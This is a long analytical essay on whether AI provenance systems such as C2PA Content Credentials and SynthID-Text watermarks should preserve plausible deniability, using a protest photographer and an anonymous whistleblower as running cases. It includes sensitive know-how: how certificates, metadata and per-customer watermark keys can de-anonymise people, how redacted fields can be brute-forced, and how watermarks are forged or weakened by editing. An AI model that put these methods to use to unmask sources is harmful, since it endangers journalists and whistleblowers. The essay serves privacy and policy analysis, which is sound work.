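# Should AI content provenance systems preserve plausible deniability?

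## What provenance systems prove and what it means to deny it

Content provenance is a record of where a digital file came from and what people or software did to it afterwards. A provenance system attaches this record to a photograph, a recording or a text so that others can check it. Some systems sign a description of the file's history and store it with the file. Others hide a watermark in the content itself, a pattern that only a detector with the right key can find. A company that runs an AI model may also keep its own record of what the model generated.

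The main standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a collaboration of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Its records are called Content Credentials, and each contains a signed package of statements called a manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in October 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to write them, and image generators now attach them to their output. The EU has required AI providers in its market to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites that duty as the reason for watermarking text from new Claude models.

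Provenance evidence can tie a person to a file long after that person wants the link to end. Plausible deniability is the ability to make a denial that a real listener, such as a juror or an employer, would find believable. Whether provenance systems should preserve it depends on what the evidence proves, to whom, and about whom.

### Two cases and three claims

Suppose a demonstrator photographs a street protest with a phone that attaches a Content Credential to every picture, and one picture shows a police officer striking a man on the ground. Suppose also that an employee of a chemical plant drafts a statement about safety failures there with an AI writing tool, reworks the draft and publishes it anonymously.

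Provenance evidence may support three different claims about a file: that AI helped make it, that a particular person or device made it, and that the event it depicts or describes happened.

A watermark is mainly evidence that AI was involved. In October 2026 images of a "Pink Panther" protester in France spread widely, and Full Fact's *Viral imagery of Pink Panther protester in France is AI-generated* (2026) identified Google's invisible SynthID watermark in several of them. Garbled lettering and recycled photographs of older protests were further evidence. However, Anthropic acknowledges that its text watermark can show only that Claude was likely involved at some point, and cannot separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The plant employee therefore has a reason to deny using AI even with nothing to hide about the facts, because readers may take a detected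 mark to mean that a machine invented the complaint. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* reports the same worry among Claude users, along with one commenter's retort that only liars would object to watermarks. That retort has some force against a person who passes off generated essays as their own, but little against the employee, whose readers mainly need to know whether the valves leak.

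Authorship matters to both people because the police may want to find the photographer and the plant's managers may want to find the employee. A Content Credential ties the picture to a signer, meaning the person, device or organisation whose key signed it, while a detected watermark like Anthropic's ties the statement only to a model. Similarly, a positive result from OpenAI's image-checking tool does not identify who created the content or why.

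The public needs to know whether the officer struck the man and whether the plant is unsafe, but no provenance system proves either. C2PA (2025) says a successful check shows that the provenance information is well formed, has not been tampered with, and was signed by someone associated with a known trust list, but not whether the information is true. A phone filming a staged beating would therefore still produce a valid credential. A critical study, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), finds only two security claims in the specifications, that a verifier can detect tampering with the credential and that it can detect changes to certain bits of the file. The study adds that promotional material has sometimes promised more.

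Doubt about events causes harm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that in April 2024, unknown actors used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Al Shifa Hospital, then circulated the image as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin traced the original, but the doctored version kept circulating. Since 2018, the advantage a guilty person gains when genuine evidence can be dismissed as fake has been called the liar's dividend. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, describes a related harm to women under threat of execution in Iranian prisons. People who said they were defending these women enhanced real photographs with AI until they looked manufactured, which made the cases harder to defend.

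If a credential cannot directly prove that an event happened, viewers need another reason to believe it. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), trust in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts whoever signed it. This is central to the conflict over deniability, because the public would believe a picture more readily if it knew who took it, but being identified is what the photographer has most to fear. A system could ease the conflict by showing that an untampered camera recorded the scene, without showing whose camera it was. Young and colleagues think this takes better hardware than most people own. They judge that a conventional offline camera cannot supply high-confidence provenance, and that capture devices need a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that guards the signing key.

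### The cryptography behind the evidence

A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure computes from a file. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash, so the hash can represent the exact file.

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. In a Content Credential, the signature covers a manifest that contains a hash of the picture, so a verifier will detect changes to either.

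A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer that verifiers already trust, that a public key belongs to a particular person, product or organisation. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, as secure websites do, and maintains its own list of trusted issuers.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. The photographer might prove that the signed location lies inside the city without disclosing its coordinates. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies such proofs to C2PA's signed statements, and one use is keeping locations private.

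A watermark key is the secret that determines where the hidden pattern goes and lets someone find it again. When a language model writes, it often uses a random number to choose between similarly likely words. Anthropic's method derives those numbers from the key and the few preceding words. Readers see ordinary text, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices follow it. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. The test returns a probability, which becomes more conclusive as the passage gets longer. The employee therefore has some room to say the detector erred, while a valid signature gives the photographer no comparable room.

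### Transferable proof, two kinds of deniability, and coercion

The signature on the photograph is transferable proof, meaning that a recipient can pass it on and it will still convince a stranger. If the photographer sends the picture to a journalist and the police later seize the journalist's phone, the police can run the same check the journalist ran and be just as certain of the result.

*SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes a case in which the recipient wants to know who sent a message but the sender does not want the evidence to convince anyone else. A shared-key authentication code satisfies both. The photographer and the journalist agree on a secret key, and the photographer sends the picture with a short code computed from the picture and the key. The journalist did not compute the code and knows that only the photographer also has the key, so the picture must have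 come from the photographer. The police cannot tell which of the two computed the code, even if they have the picture, the code and the key.

This is cryptographic deniability: the technical record gives outsiders no proof, because others could have produced the same record. *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (2020) defines it, roughly, as the impossibility of building a cryptographic proof from algorithmic evidence alone that would let a third party, the judge, decide whether someone took part in an exchange or sent a certain message. Fischlin and Mazaheri (2015), in *Notions of Deniable Message Authentication*, turn this into a mathematical test. For every method of collecting evidence from real exchanges there must exist a simulator, a program without the sender's private key that fabricates evidence of its own. The scheme is deniable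 if, for every efficient judge J,

|Pr[J accepts the simulated evidence] − Pr[J accepts the real evidence]| ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n, in practice the key length, grows. An ordinary signature fails the test in its full form, since a simulator that could produce one without the private key would be a forger.

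Plausible deniability depends on whether people would believe a denial, so a denial can fail without cryptographic proof or succeed despite it. Suppose the photographer used the shared-key code, but a shop's security camera shows the photographer on that corner with a phone raised, and the journalist testifies. The code itself proves nothing, but few jurors would accept the denial. Now suppose the picture carries a full signature from the photographer's phone, and three friends confirm that the photographer had lent the phone out that afternoon. The denial is believable even though the transferable proof stands, because a signature identifies a key, not the person holding the phone.

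Research on hidden messaging sets a demanding standard for plausibility. *Wink* (2022) requires a plausible alternative explanation for every action an adversary observes, and notes that simply using a niche deniability tool will look suspicious. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) uses an economic model to separate secrecy, which keeps an observer from learning a message's content, from plausible deniability, which keeps the observer from inferring hidden information from what the recipient then does. Some ordinary preference must account for the recipient's action, whatever the recipient's own tastes. A journalist who acts on an encrypted tip by visiting an obscure side street the morning after a protest fails that standard, however strong the encryption.

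Coercion is pressure, legal or not, that makes a person or a custodian reveal keys, records or authorship. A custodian is any party, such as an issuer or an AI provider, that stores data that can link content to a person. Deniable encryption addresses one form of coercion. *Plausible Deniability over Broadcast Channels* (2016) explains that a recipient summoned by a judge can hand over a fake key that decrypts the message to something innocent. This would help the photographer if a message were intercepted, but not if a signed picture were already online. Hardware can also undo the deniability of the shared-key design. *KeyForge* (2019) cites research showing that trusted hardware can circumvent deniability in many protocols. Here, the journalist's device could certify that it only received codes and never computed one, which would remove the alternative explanation the photographer was relying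 on.

### What exactly a person denies

A person may deny that any exchange took place, deny having sent particular content, or deny being its source. Fischlin and Mazaheri define each kind of deniability by what the simulator may use. For full deniability, it may use only the known keys, so the photographer could deny ever having contacted the journalist. For content deniability, it may also use genuine exchanges about other messages, so the photographer would have to admit the contact but could claim to have sent a different picture. For source deniability, it may use the recipient's exchanges with other senders, so the photographer could say that the picture came from somebody else. Fischlin and Mazaheri also define deniability of the time, the context and the recipient.

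Fischlin and Mazaheri's results for ordinary signatures closely fit the case of the protest photograph. A signature rules out denying the content or the source, but the photographer can still deny having given the picture to this journalist, provided that the signed data does not name a recipient. Deniability of time depends on what the signer signed. If the data contains today's newspaper headline, the signature must date from today or later. A trusted time-stamp in a Content Credential shows that this exact file and manifest already existed at a given moment, so the headline and time-stamp together would show that the signing happened within a narrow period. Shared-key codes preserve more deniability in all these respects, but only if the parties set up the key in a deniable way. Fischlin and Mazaheri find that if the parties sign the key exchange with their long-term keys, deniability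 of the source and the recipient may fail.

The watermark in the statement already leaves open who wrote it, but the employee would like to deny an exchange with the AI tool.

### The developer's denial and the user's

If someone publishes instructions for a poison that carry the watermark of an AI company's model, the company will want to be able to say truthfully that its model never wrote them. According to *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), the purpose of unforgeable watermarks is to stop malicious actors from falsely attributing harmful content to a provider. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) explain that soundness, the usual protection against false positives, covers only writers who work independently of the keys. A forger can study marked outputs, or try drafts on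 a detector, until a text far from anything the model wrote sets the detector off. Under their scheme, with overwhelming probability, an attacker's text passes verification if and only if it is close to a response the attacker obtained from the model, as measured by the number of substituted symbols.

Such a scheme strengthens the company's true denials and prevents false ones. It can be less welcome to the user, because it also lets a verifier recover the original passage from which a marked text derives. Lin and colleagues give the example of an instructor recovering the AI text that a student approximately copied. In the case of the plant statement, recovery could expose the AI draft, and the employee could no longer claim to have used the tool only for spelling. Comparing the draft with the statement might also show how much the employee rewrote.

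Recovery alone would still not identify the employee, but a log might. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines attribution in terms of a ledger, an append-only record of the prompts and responses exchanged between a model and its user. The paper's ledger is an abstraction, but a provider that kept a real one with its account records could find out in a single search whether its model wrote a text and which customer asked for it.

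### Who can check, whom the evidence names, how long it convinces

Designers can adjust deniability along three dials, and the cases above call for different settings of each.

Provenance systems differ in who can check the evidence. Anyone with the right software can verify a Content Credential, but access to text watermark detectors is currently much more restricted. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of its detector for regulators, law enforcement, media, researchers and a few other groups, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI approves researchers and expert organisations case by case. A closed detector protects the employee from casual accusers but not from the police, and it prevents the employee from contesting a result by running the test again. *Watermarks Without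 Verification* (2026) sorts disputed claims about text watermarks by what it would take to settle them, and finds that some need the vendor's cooperation while others need standards and audit institutions that do not yet exist. A design goal in *VOW* (2026) is a detection record that outsiders who have the text can check against a commitment the provider made earlier. Such a record would make the provider more accountable, but it would also turn a private finding about the employee's text into proof that others could verify.

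Designers can also choose whom the evidence identifies: nobody, a model, a type of camera, an account or a person. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the chat, but users without the key can't check this. Other watermarks can hold a message of several bits, enough for an account number. *PURA* (2026) proposes such a watermark. It recommends messages without personal information by default, warns of surveillance, and cautions against punishing anyone on a watermark result alone.

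The last design choice is how long the evidence stays convincing. Without a time-stamp, a C2PA manifest becomes invalid when the signing certificate expires. Signers who want lasting evidence can add a trusted time-stamp, at signing or later, to keep the manifest valid after that date. Editing weakens text watermarks more than time does. In the OpenAI tests that Rijo reports, detection falls to 17 per cent once a quarter of the words have changed.

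The public is best served if anyone can check the evidence for the photograph, if that evidence identifies its source only as a genuine camera, and if it lasts until the officer's trial. The photographer could accept all of this, since almost all the danger comes from being named. Their interests conflict if the court also wants a witness who can say where the camera stood and what happened before the picture was taken.

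## How signed credentials link a file to its signer

Whether a Content Credential can authenticate the protest photograph without exposing the photographer depends on what the phone writes into the file and what other people's software adds later. C2PA sets the rules in a technical specification. The current version, 2.5, came out in October 2026.

### What the phone writes

When the photographer presses the shutter, the phone computes a hash of the picture. The manifest will be stored in the same file, so the hash skips the bytes the manifest will occupy, and the phone records which bytes it skipped. This hash is called a hard binding because changing any other byte breaks the match. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces a 256-bit output for a file of any size.

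The phone then writes a set of assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. At least one must describe an action, here the phone's creation of the picture, and include a code for the kind of source, such as a camera or an AI model. Other assertions may hold the location, capture time, phone model or a thumbnail.

Next, the camera software lists the hash of every assertion in a short record called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key that the phone keeps in protected hardware. If A₁ to Aₖ are the assertions, H is the hash function and sk is the private key, then

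claim = (H(A₁), H(A₂), …, H(Aₖ), details of the software)

signature = Sign(sk, claim)

One of the assertions contains the hash of the picture, so the signature covers the picture as well as details such as the location.

The phone puts its X.509 certificate next to the signature. The certificate contains the public key, the issuer's name, a serial number, the holder's name and the certificate's start and expiry dates. In the current generation of the standard, the holder is normally a product, such as a camera app, not a person. C2PA prefers existing standards like X.509 because companies can adopt them easily. Websites use these certificates so that visitors can recognise them on every visit, but the photographer wants to avoid that kind of recognition.

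If the phone is online, it also sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority. The authority signs the hash together with the current time and sends the result back for the phone to store in the manifest.

### How a verifier checks it

The journalist who receives the picture opens it in a checking tool. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), separately checks the signature, the time-stamp, revocation, the assertions, any earlier files used to make this one, and the content itself. The tool recomputes each hash and tests the signature against the public key. It then follows the chain from the phone's certificate up to an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and looks up the time-stamping authority on a separate list. A manifest with the right structure is well-formed. If its hashes and signature also match, it is valid, and if the certificate also leads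 to a listed issuer, it is trusted.

C2PA retired its interim trust list at the end of 2025 and replaced it with one tied to a formal conformance programme. Leica, Nikon and Canon had not joined the programme as of mid-2026, so conforming platforms may not trust their cameras' signatures. An untrusted signature makes the picture weaker evidence against the police officer, but it does not make the photographer more anonymous, because the file contains the same certificate whether or not its issuer is on the list.

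Flaws in the signing process have a similarly uneven effect. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user found a way to get a valid signature on a mixture of authentic and inauthentic images. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan showed that someone with full control of an Android phone can make its protected hardware sign fabricated pictures. Such flaws help a person deny that the pictured event happened, but they are much less help in denying a connection to the phone, because a forger still needs that phone to sign the picture.

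### What can identify the photographer

A credential with no name in it can still contain a good deal of identifying information.

| Part of the credential | What it contains | How it can lead to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Serial number and public key | Matches other files signed with the same certificate; the issuer may know the customer |
| Device data | Make and model, sometimes a serial number | Matches sales, repair or warranty records |
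| Location | Coordinates of the scene | Narrows the search to people whose phones were there |
| Time | Time of capture and trusted time-stamp | Tells investigators which minutes of security footage to watch |
| Edit history | Software used, actions taken, earlier versions | Reveals unusual tools and restores removed material |
| Identity assertion | A name, organisation or online account | Names the person directly |

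Ordinary metadata can help identify a signer without naming them. *Metadata Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, gives an example record that lists a document's creation date, the program that made it and the exact release of the software that produced the PDF. If the plant employee published the safety statement with a similar record, and only one office at the plant still ran that release, managers could trace the statement to that office.

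The identity assertion is optional. Earlier versions of C2PA's standard covered personal identity in the core specification, but a separate group, formerly called the Creator Assertions Working Group, now maintains that part. Under this group's *Identity Assertion*, a named person or organisation uses their own credential to sign references to chosen assertions in the manifest. This signature is separate from the camera software's, so the file carries both. The specification calls the resulting link "non-repudiable", the opposite of deniable. If a picture carries a signature made with the photographer's personal credential, the excuse that a friend had borrowed the phone is much harder to believe.

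### Two photographs, one certificate

Suppose the photographer switches off location data and attaches no identity assertion to the protest picture. Two months earlier, however, they photographed a friend's wedding with the same phone and put that picture on their professional website with an identity assertion, because they wanted credit for it.

If the phone uses one certificate for all its pictures, the police can connect the two in three steps:

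1. They open the protest picture in a free tool and copy the certificate's serial number and public key.
2. They search a collection of published pictures for the same values and find the wedding picture.
3. They read the name in the wedding picture's identity assertion.

Both signatures match the same public key, so the same private key made both. The police needed no court order and no help from the phone's maker. The order of events doesn't matter either, since a picture published under the photographer's name a year after the protest would expose them just as well. The name doesn't have to be inside the credential, because an unsigned caption or the website's address would be enough.

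The match is weaker if many phones share a certificate. If 10,000 phones share one, a match on its own leaves 10,000 candidates. Other fields can shrink that number quickly. If 2 per cent of those phones belong to people in the city, and 5 per cent run the software version recorded in the manifest, the expected number left is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10,

assuming that software versions are spread evenly between the city and everywhere else. Ten people are few enough for the police to visit. A phone that uses a fresh certificate for every picture, as some now do, removes this particular link, but not the information in the other fields.

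C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists possible harms from the standard, including police combining its data with other sources to target individuals or groups. It also describes authorities inferring suspicious behaviour or criminal intent from historical records. A collection of signed pictures would suit that purpose well, because investigators could use the signatures to group the pictures by the phone that took them, without recognising anyone's face.

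### What an edit adds

The journalist now crops the protest picture and brightens the shadows. The original signature no longer matches the new pixels, so the editing software creates a second manifest. According to C2PA's guidance, this manifest records that the software opened an existing file, lists that file as the parent of the new one, and names each change. The first manifest normally stays in the file. Both the public and the police can therefore trace the published picture back to the phone.

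A manifest may also include thumbnails of earlier versions. If the journalist cropped the picture because a shop window reflected the photographer's face, a thumbnail of the uncropped original could keep the reflection in the published file. The face may be too small to recognise at that size, but a jacket or a distinctive bag could be enough to identify the photographer.

Edit histories can also include information from other sources. If an editor combines several clips into one film, the film's manifest can list each clip as a component and may include each clip's own credential. The standard also has a category for inputs to an AI model, such as a prompt or a starting image. If the plant employee's writing tool filled in that category, the published statement could include the employee's instructions to the tool.

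A newspaper can avoid most of this by removing the phone's manifest and adding only its own. C2PA's guidance generally advises against replacing manifests, because doing so completely changes the file's recorded history, but it accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. Readers then have to trust the newspaper's judgement that the picture is genuine, as they did before cameras signed files, and the newspaper has to keep its source secret.

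### Why a time-stamp outlasts the certificate

Suppose the phone's certificate is valid from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2027, the phone signs the protest picture on 14 May 2026, and the officer's trial takes place in 2030, after the certificate has expired. Issuers generally stop tracking whether an expired key has been stolen, so a signature a thief made in 2029 could look identical to one the phone made in 2026. A verifier who cannot tell when a signature was made has good reason to reject it.

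The time-stamp answers that question. Let t be the time in the time-stamp, or the present moment if there is none. The verifier accepts the certificate's dates if

start date ≤ t ≤ expiry date.

The signature passes with the time-stamp, which sets t to 14 May 2026, but fails without it, because t is then the day of the trial. Revocation and the time-stamping authority's own certificate need separate checks. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a verifier can keep validating a signature with a trusted time-stamp indefinitely. C2PA has also added support for a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers, which could help newer signatures stay convincing for longer.

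The photographer might want the proof to lapse in 2027 and could try to ensure this by keeping the phone offline. But anyone who holds the file can prevent the lapse by adding a time stamp before the certificate expires. C2PA's guidance describes a time-stamp manifest that later software can add, most commonly when the original device was offline at signing. A newspaper could add one for its archive without asking the photographer, and the police could add one after seizing a copy.

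Even if nobody adds a timestamp, the certificate's expiry protects the photographer less than it seems to. The checking tool reports a problem, but the signature still matches the public key inside the file, and the certificate's serial number still matches the one in the wedding picture. An investigator can use both to look for the photographer's name. The photographer can argue that somebody might have stolen the key after the certificate expired, but this is hard to believe if the key never leaves the phone's protected hardware.

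Buchanan has found a way to weaken time-stamps. The phone has to skip some bytes when it hashes the file, and a dishonest signer can add part of the picture to the skipped bytes, obtain a time-stamp, and change that part later without breaking the signature. An expert could detect this by checking whether the skipped bytes extend beyond the manifest. The officer's lawyer therefore has a reason to have the file examined, but not much of a defence if the list of skipped bytes is normal.

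### What redaction removes and what it leaves

Suppose the photographer forgot to switch off location data and notices only after sending the picture to the journalist. Software that supports redaction can delete the location assertion from the original manifest without breaking the phone's signature. The phone signed a list of hashes, not the assertions themselves, and the deleted assertion's hash is still in the claim, so the signature still matches.

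A verifier who finds a hash with no assertion behind it needs to know whether someone authorised the deletion or tampered with the file. The software therefore adds a new manifest that identifies the missing assertion and records the redaction as an action, with a reason such as the presence of personal information. C2PA calls this an update manifest because the picture has not changed. The software signs it, which adds another certificate to the file. According to C2PA (2026), version 2.3 made edit histories more specific, including about redactions. Anyone who inspects the published picture can learn that somebody removed an assertion of a certain type, and roughly when.

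The hash that stays behind can also leak the deleted information if the assertion was predictable. A city ten kilometres across contains about 100 million squares one metre wide. If an investigator can guess everything in the assertion except the location, they can compute the hash for each square and find the one that matches, which takes an ordinary graphics card about a second. C2PA allows software to mix random data into an assertion before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible as long as the redaction deletes the random data too.

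C2PA allows redaction only of assertions, and it excludes the record of actions and the hashes that bind the manifest to the picture. The phone's certificate is not an assertion, and a verifier cannot check the signature without it. A photographer can therefore redact a name or a location, but not the serial number that led the police to the wedding picture. Redaction also does not change the copy already on the journalist's laptop.

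Encryption is another way to hide a field. C2PA's guidance suggests that software could encrypt the details of the capture device, so that only people with the key can read them. This is more flexible than deletion, because the photographer could later decrypt the field for a court. But the police could also demand the key, and whoever holds it may have to hand it over.

### Recovering a credential after someone strips it

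Many people remove credentials from their files without meaning to. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video with a Content Credential to eight social media platforms, and none of them preserved the manifest. Screenshots don't include the manifest either. The protest picture might therefore circulate widely with no visible connection to the phone. This would make the photographer safer but give the public weaker evidence.

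Durable credentials are designed to undo this loss. Whoever publishes the picture stores a copy of the manifest in an online database called a manifest repository, and links the copy to the picture in a way that survives resizing and compression. C2PA calls this link a soft binding. It can be an invisible watermark containing a unique identifier, or a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture's appearance that changes little when the picture is resized.

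If a copy has lost its manifest, a lookup tool can extract the identifier from the watermark and use it to retrieve the matching manifest from the repository. Somebody could copy the watermark into an unrelated picture, so the manifest can also store a fingerprint of the original for the tool to compare with the picture. If the picture has no watermark, the tool can search by fingerprint alone. Because fingerprints match approximately, C2PA's guidance recommends that a person check the result before relying on it.

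The fingerprint search matters most for the photographer because it needs nothing hidden in the picture. Even if someone deletes the metadata or removes the watermark, a searcher may still find the original manifest if a repository holds a copy. Someone other than the photographer may have put it there. In one example from the guidance, a news publisher adds a soft binding to a photojournalist's work and stores the manifest with a consortium of news providers.

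C2PA's guidance includes an example very close to the protest case. Alice, a citizen journalist, films major civil unrest and stores the manifest with a consortium of news organisations. Years later, Mallory replaces the manifest with a new one and presents the video as evidence of a recent event. A news producer looks up the video, finds Alice's earlier manifest and rejects Mallory's story. This benefits the public, and Alice too if she wants people to know what she saw. But a police force with access to the repository could run the same search, and the manifest would lead them to Alice's device, even many years after she filmed the video.

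C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their manifests, or decide which ones the public can search. A creator could keep a detailed manifest for private cataloguing and publish a redacted one. That protects Alice from strangers, but the repository still holds the detailed copy, and the police can ask for it. The law determines whether the repository must comply and whether Alice can make it delete the copy.

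### The privacy promises and the products

C2PA's guiding principles include respect for privacy and personal control of data. An older edition of its *Content Credentials* specification stated that creators and publishers "always have control" over the provenance data included with their work. A later edition instead says that implementers are "strongly encouraged" to let creators control certain provenance data. The later wording is more accurate because a written standard cannot guarantee how each implementer designs its settings, and C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials.

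*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, has the gap between the standard and the products as one of its main concerns. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that the specifications allow redaction of some sensitive metadata and call for systems to let creators opt in, but warn that products could override these protections. They also find that companies can connect commercial and government identity systems to C2PA records. Some people who use the standard want this, because a permanently attached name helps them assert their rights over their work, while others do not want anyone to identify them. The protest photographer wants to be named on some days and anonymous on others, which is how the wedding picture came to name them.

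Kaye and Dixon also point out that a missing credential can count against a file. If platforms and newsrooms come to treat unsigned pictures as suspect, the photographer can still refuse to sign, but fewer people will believe the picture. They note that C2PA, in its own study of potential harms, accepts that the standard could lead to loss of control over personal information and to enforced suppression of speech. Kaye and Dixon's study predates the latest specification and does not assess the conformance programme. A well-designed programme could reduce some of these risks by testing products against privacy requirements, but it would not remove the pressure to sign.

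That pressure can come from a contract as well as from public opinion. In *c2pa*, a page of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary film-maker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to give it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her production software supports C2PA, and she uses it because her international distributors require it, although C2PA's principles leave that choice to her. When she installed the software, she filled in her name, email address and country, as she would for any other program. She has used no AI, but the credentials the software adds could reveal who she is.

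## What AI watermarks and generation logs reveal about users

The plant employee drafted the safety statement with an AI tool and published it without a name, so no certificate connects the text to them. But the tool may have left a pattern in the wording, and its provider may have kept a record of the draft. How much the pattern reveals about the employee depends mainly on how the provider assigns its secret keys.

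### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

Google has watermarked the answers of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only the picking. Suppose the employee's draft so far reads "The valve had started to", and treat each word as one token. With three rounds, the method works like this:

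1. The software feeds the last four tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which returns a number called the seed.
2. The seed determines three g-values for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round. Each g-value is 0 or 1, and to anyone without the key it looks like the result of a coin toss.
3. The software draws eight candidates using the model's own probabilities. Say "leak" comes up four times, "drip" three times and "fail" once.
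4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the word with the higher first g-value goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The second g-values reduce the remaining four candidates to two, and the third reduce the two to one. The winner becomes the next word.

Suppose the seed gives these values:

| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leak | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| drip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
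| fail | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the first round pairs "leak" with "drip", "leak" with "leak", "drip" with "fail", and "leak" with "drip", and the coin toss favours "drip" over "fail", then three copies of "drip" and one of "leak" go through. In the second round, "leak" beats one "drip", and the other two copies of "drip" meet each other. "Drip" then beats "leak" in the final. A different key would have produced a different table, and the chosen word might have been "leak".

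Averaged over all possible seeds, the watermark doesn't change the probability of each word, so readers don't notice it. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users approved of them.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. At each position it recomputes the seed, looks up the g-values of the word that is there, and averages all of them:

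Score(x) = (1 / mT) × Σₜ Σₗ gₗ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, xₜ is the token at position t, rₜ is the seed there, and gₗ is the g-value for round l. Unmarked text scores about 0.5, and marked text scores higher because tokens with more 1s are more likely to be chosen. Dathathri and colleagues mostly use 30 rounds, so a 200-token passage has 6,000 g-values. If these behave like independent coin tosses, about one unmarked passage in a hundred will score above 0.515.

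When the model is almost certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the key has no influence. The mark is therefore weak in short answers, factual statements and computer code. *Watermarks Without Verification* measured this with Google's public software on two open models. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. On code it did barely better than guessing. The test used the simple average above, so Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may be more sensitive.

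### One key or a hundred million

The key is used only in step 1. If every customer's text uses the same key, a high score indicates that the model probably chose many of the words, but it gives no information about who asked for them.

If the provider gives each customer a different key, the steps are the same, the text reads just as well, and the software adds nothing to it. But the provider can now score the employee's statement against every key, and the one that matches identifies the employee's account.

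With many customers, this search produces false matches. Suppose the provider has 100 million keys and sets the threshold so that an unrelated key matches a text only once in a million tests. The expected number of innocent matches is

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100.

The employee would be one name in a list of about 101. To keep the chance of any innocent match for one text to about 1 per cent, the provider needs a false-positive rate α per key such that

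100,000,000 × α = 0.01, so α = 1/10,000,000,000,

or one in 10 billion. If it checks 10,000 texts a year and wants the same assurance for the whole year, it needs one in 100 trillion.

A stricter threshold requires a longer text, because each word adds only a little evidence. If g-values behave like coin tosses, the length needed grows with the square of the threshold's distance from 0.5, measured in standard deviations. In the open-model test, the detector caught half of the marked prose at roughly 300 tokens. Scaling up from there gives these estimates:

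| Keys tested | False-positive rate per key for a 1 per cent overall risk | Length at which the detector catches half of marked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 300 tokens |
| 200 | 1 in 20,000 | about 840 tokens |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | about 2,200 tokens |

The true lengths are probably greater, since detection in that test improved more slowly with length than the formula predicts. Still, the table shows that less text is needed when the provider has a list of suspects. A statement of 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, is probably too short to pick the employee out of 100 million customers, but it may be long enough if the provider tests only the accounts of the plant's 200 workers.

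Strict thresholds also depend on accurate statistics. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 100,000 Wikipedia passages against ten keys each, which produced many more false positives than the usual formula predicted. The main cause was repetition. A repeated phrase produces the same seed and the same g-values each time, but the formula treats each repeat as independent evidence. Under an earlier type of watermark, one ordinary passage about a genus of insects, full of repeated formatting, scored so high that the formula gave a 1 in 10²¹ chance of it happening by accident. With 100 million keys to test, some innocent customer's key is likely to favour a repeated phrase. Fernandez and colleagues largely fixed the problem by counting each combination of context and token only once. But a million tests cannot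 confirm an error rate of one in 10 billion, so at that level a provider has to rely on the mathematics.

### Marks that contain an account number

Testing 100 million keys is also slow. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) proposes a faster method, writing the customer's number into the text in binary. For 100 million customers, 27 bits are enough, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. The provider creates two keys for each of the 27 positions, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks the text with the 27 keys that encode the customer's number. The detector then tests 54 keys instead of 100 million.

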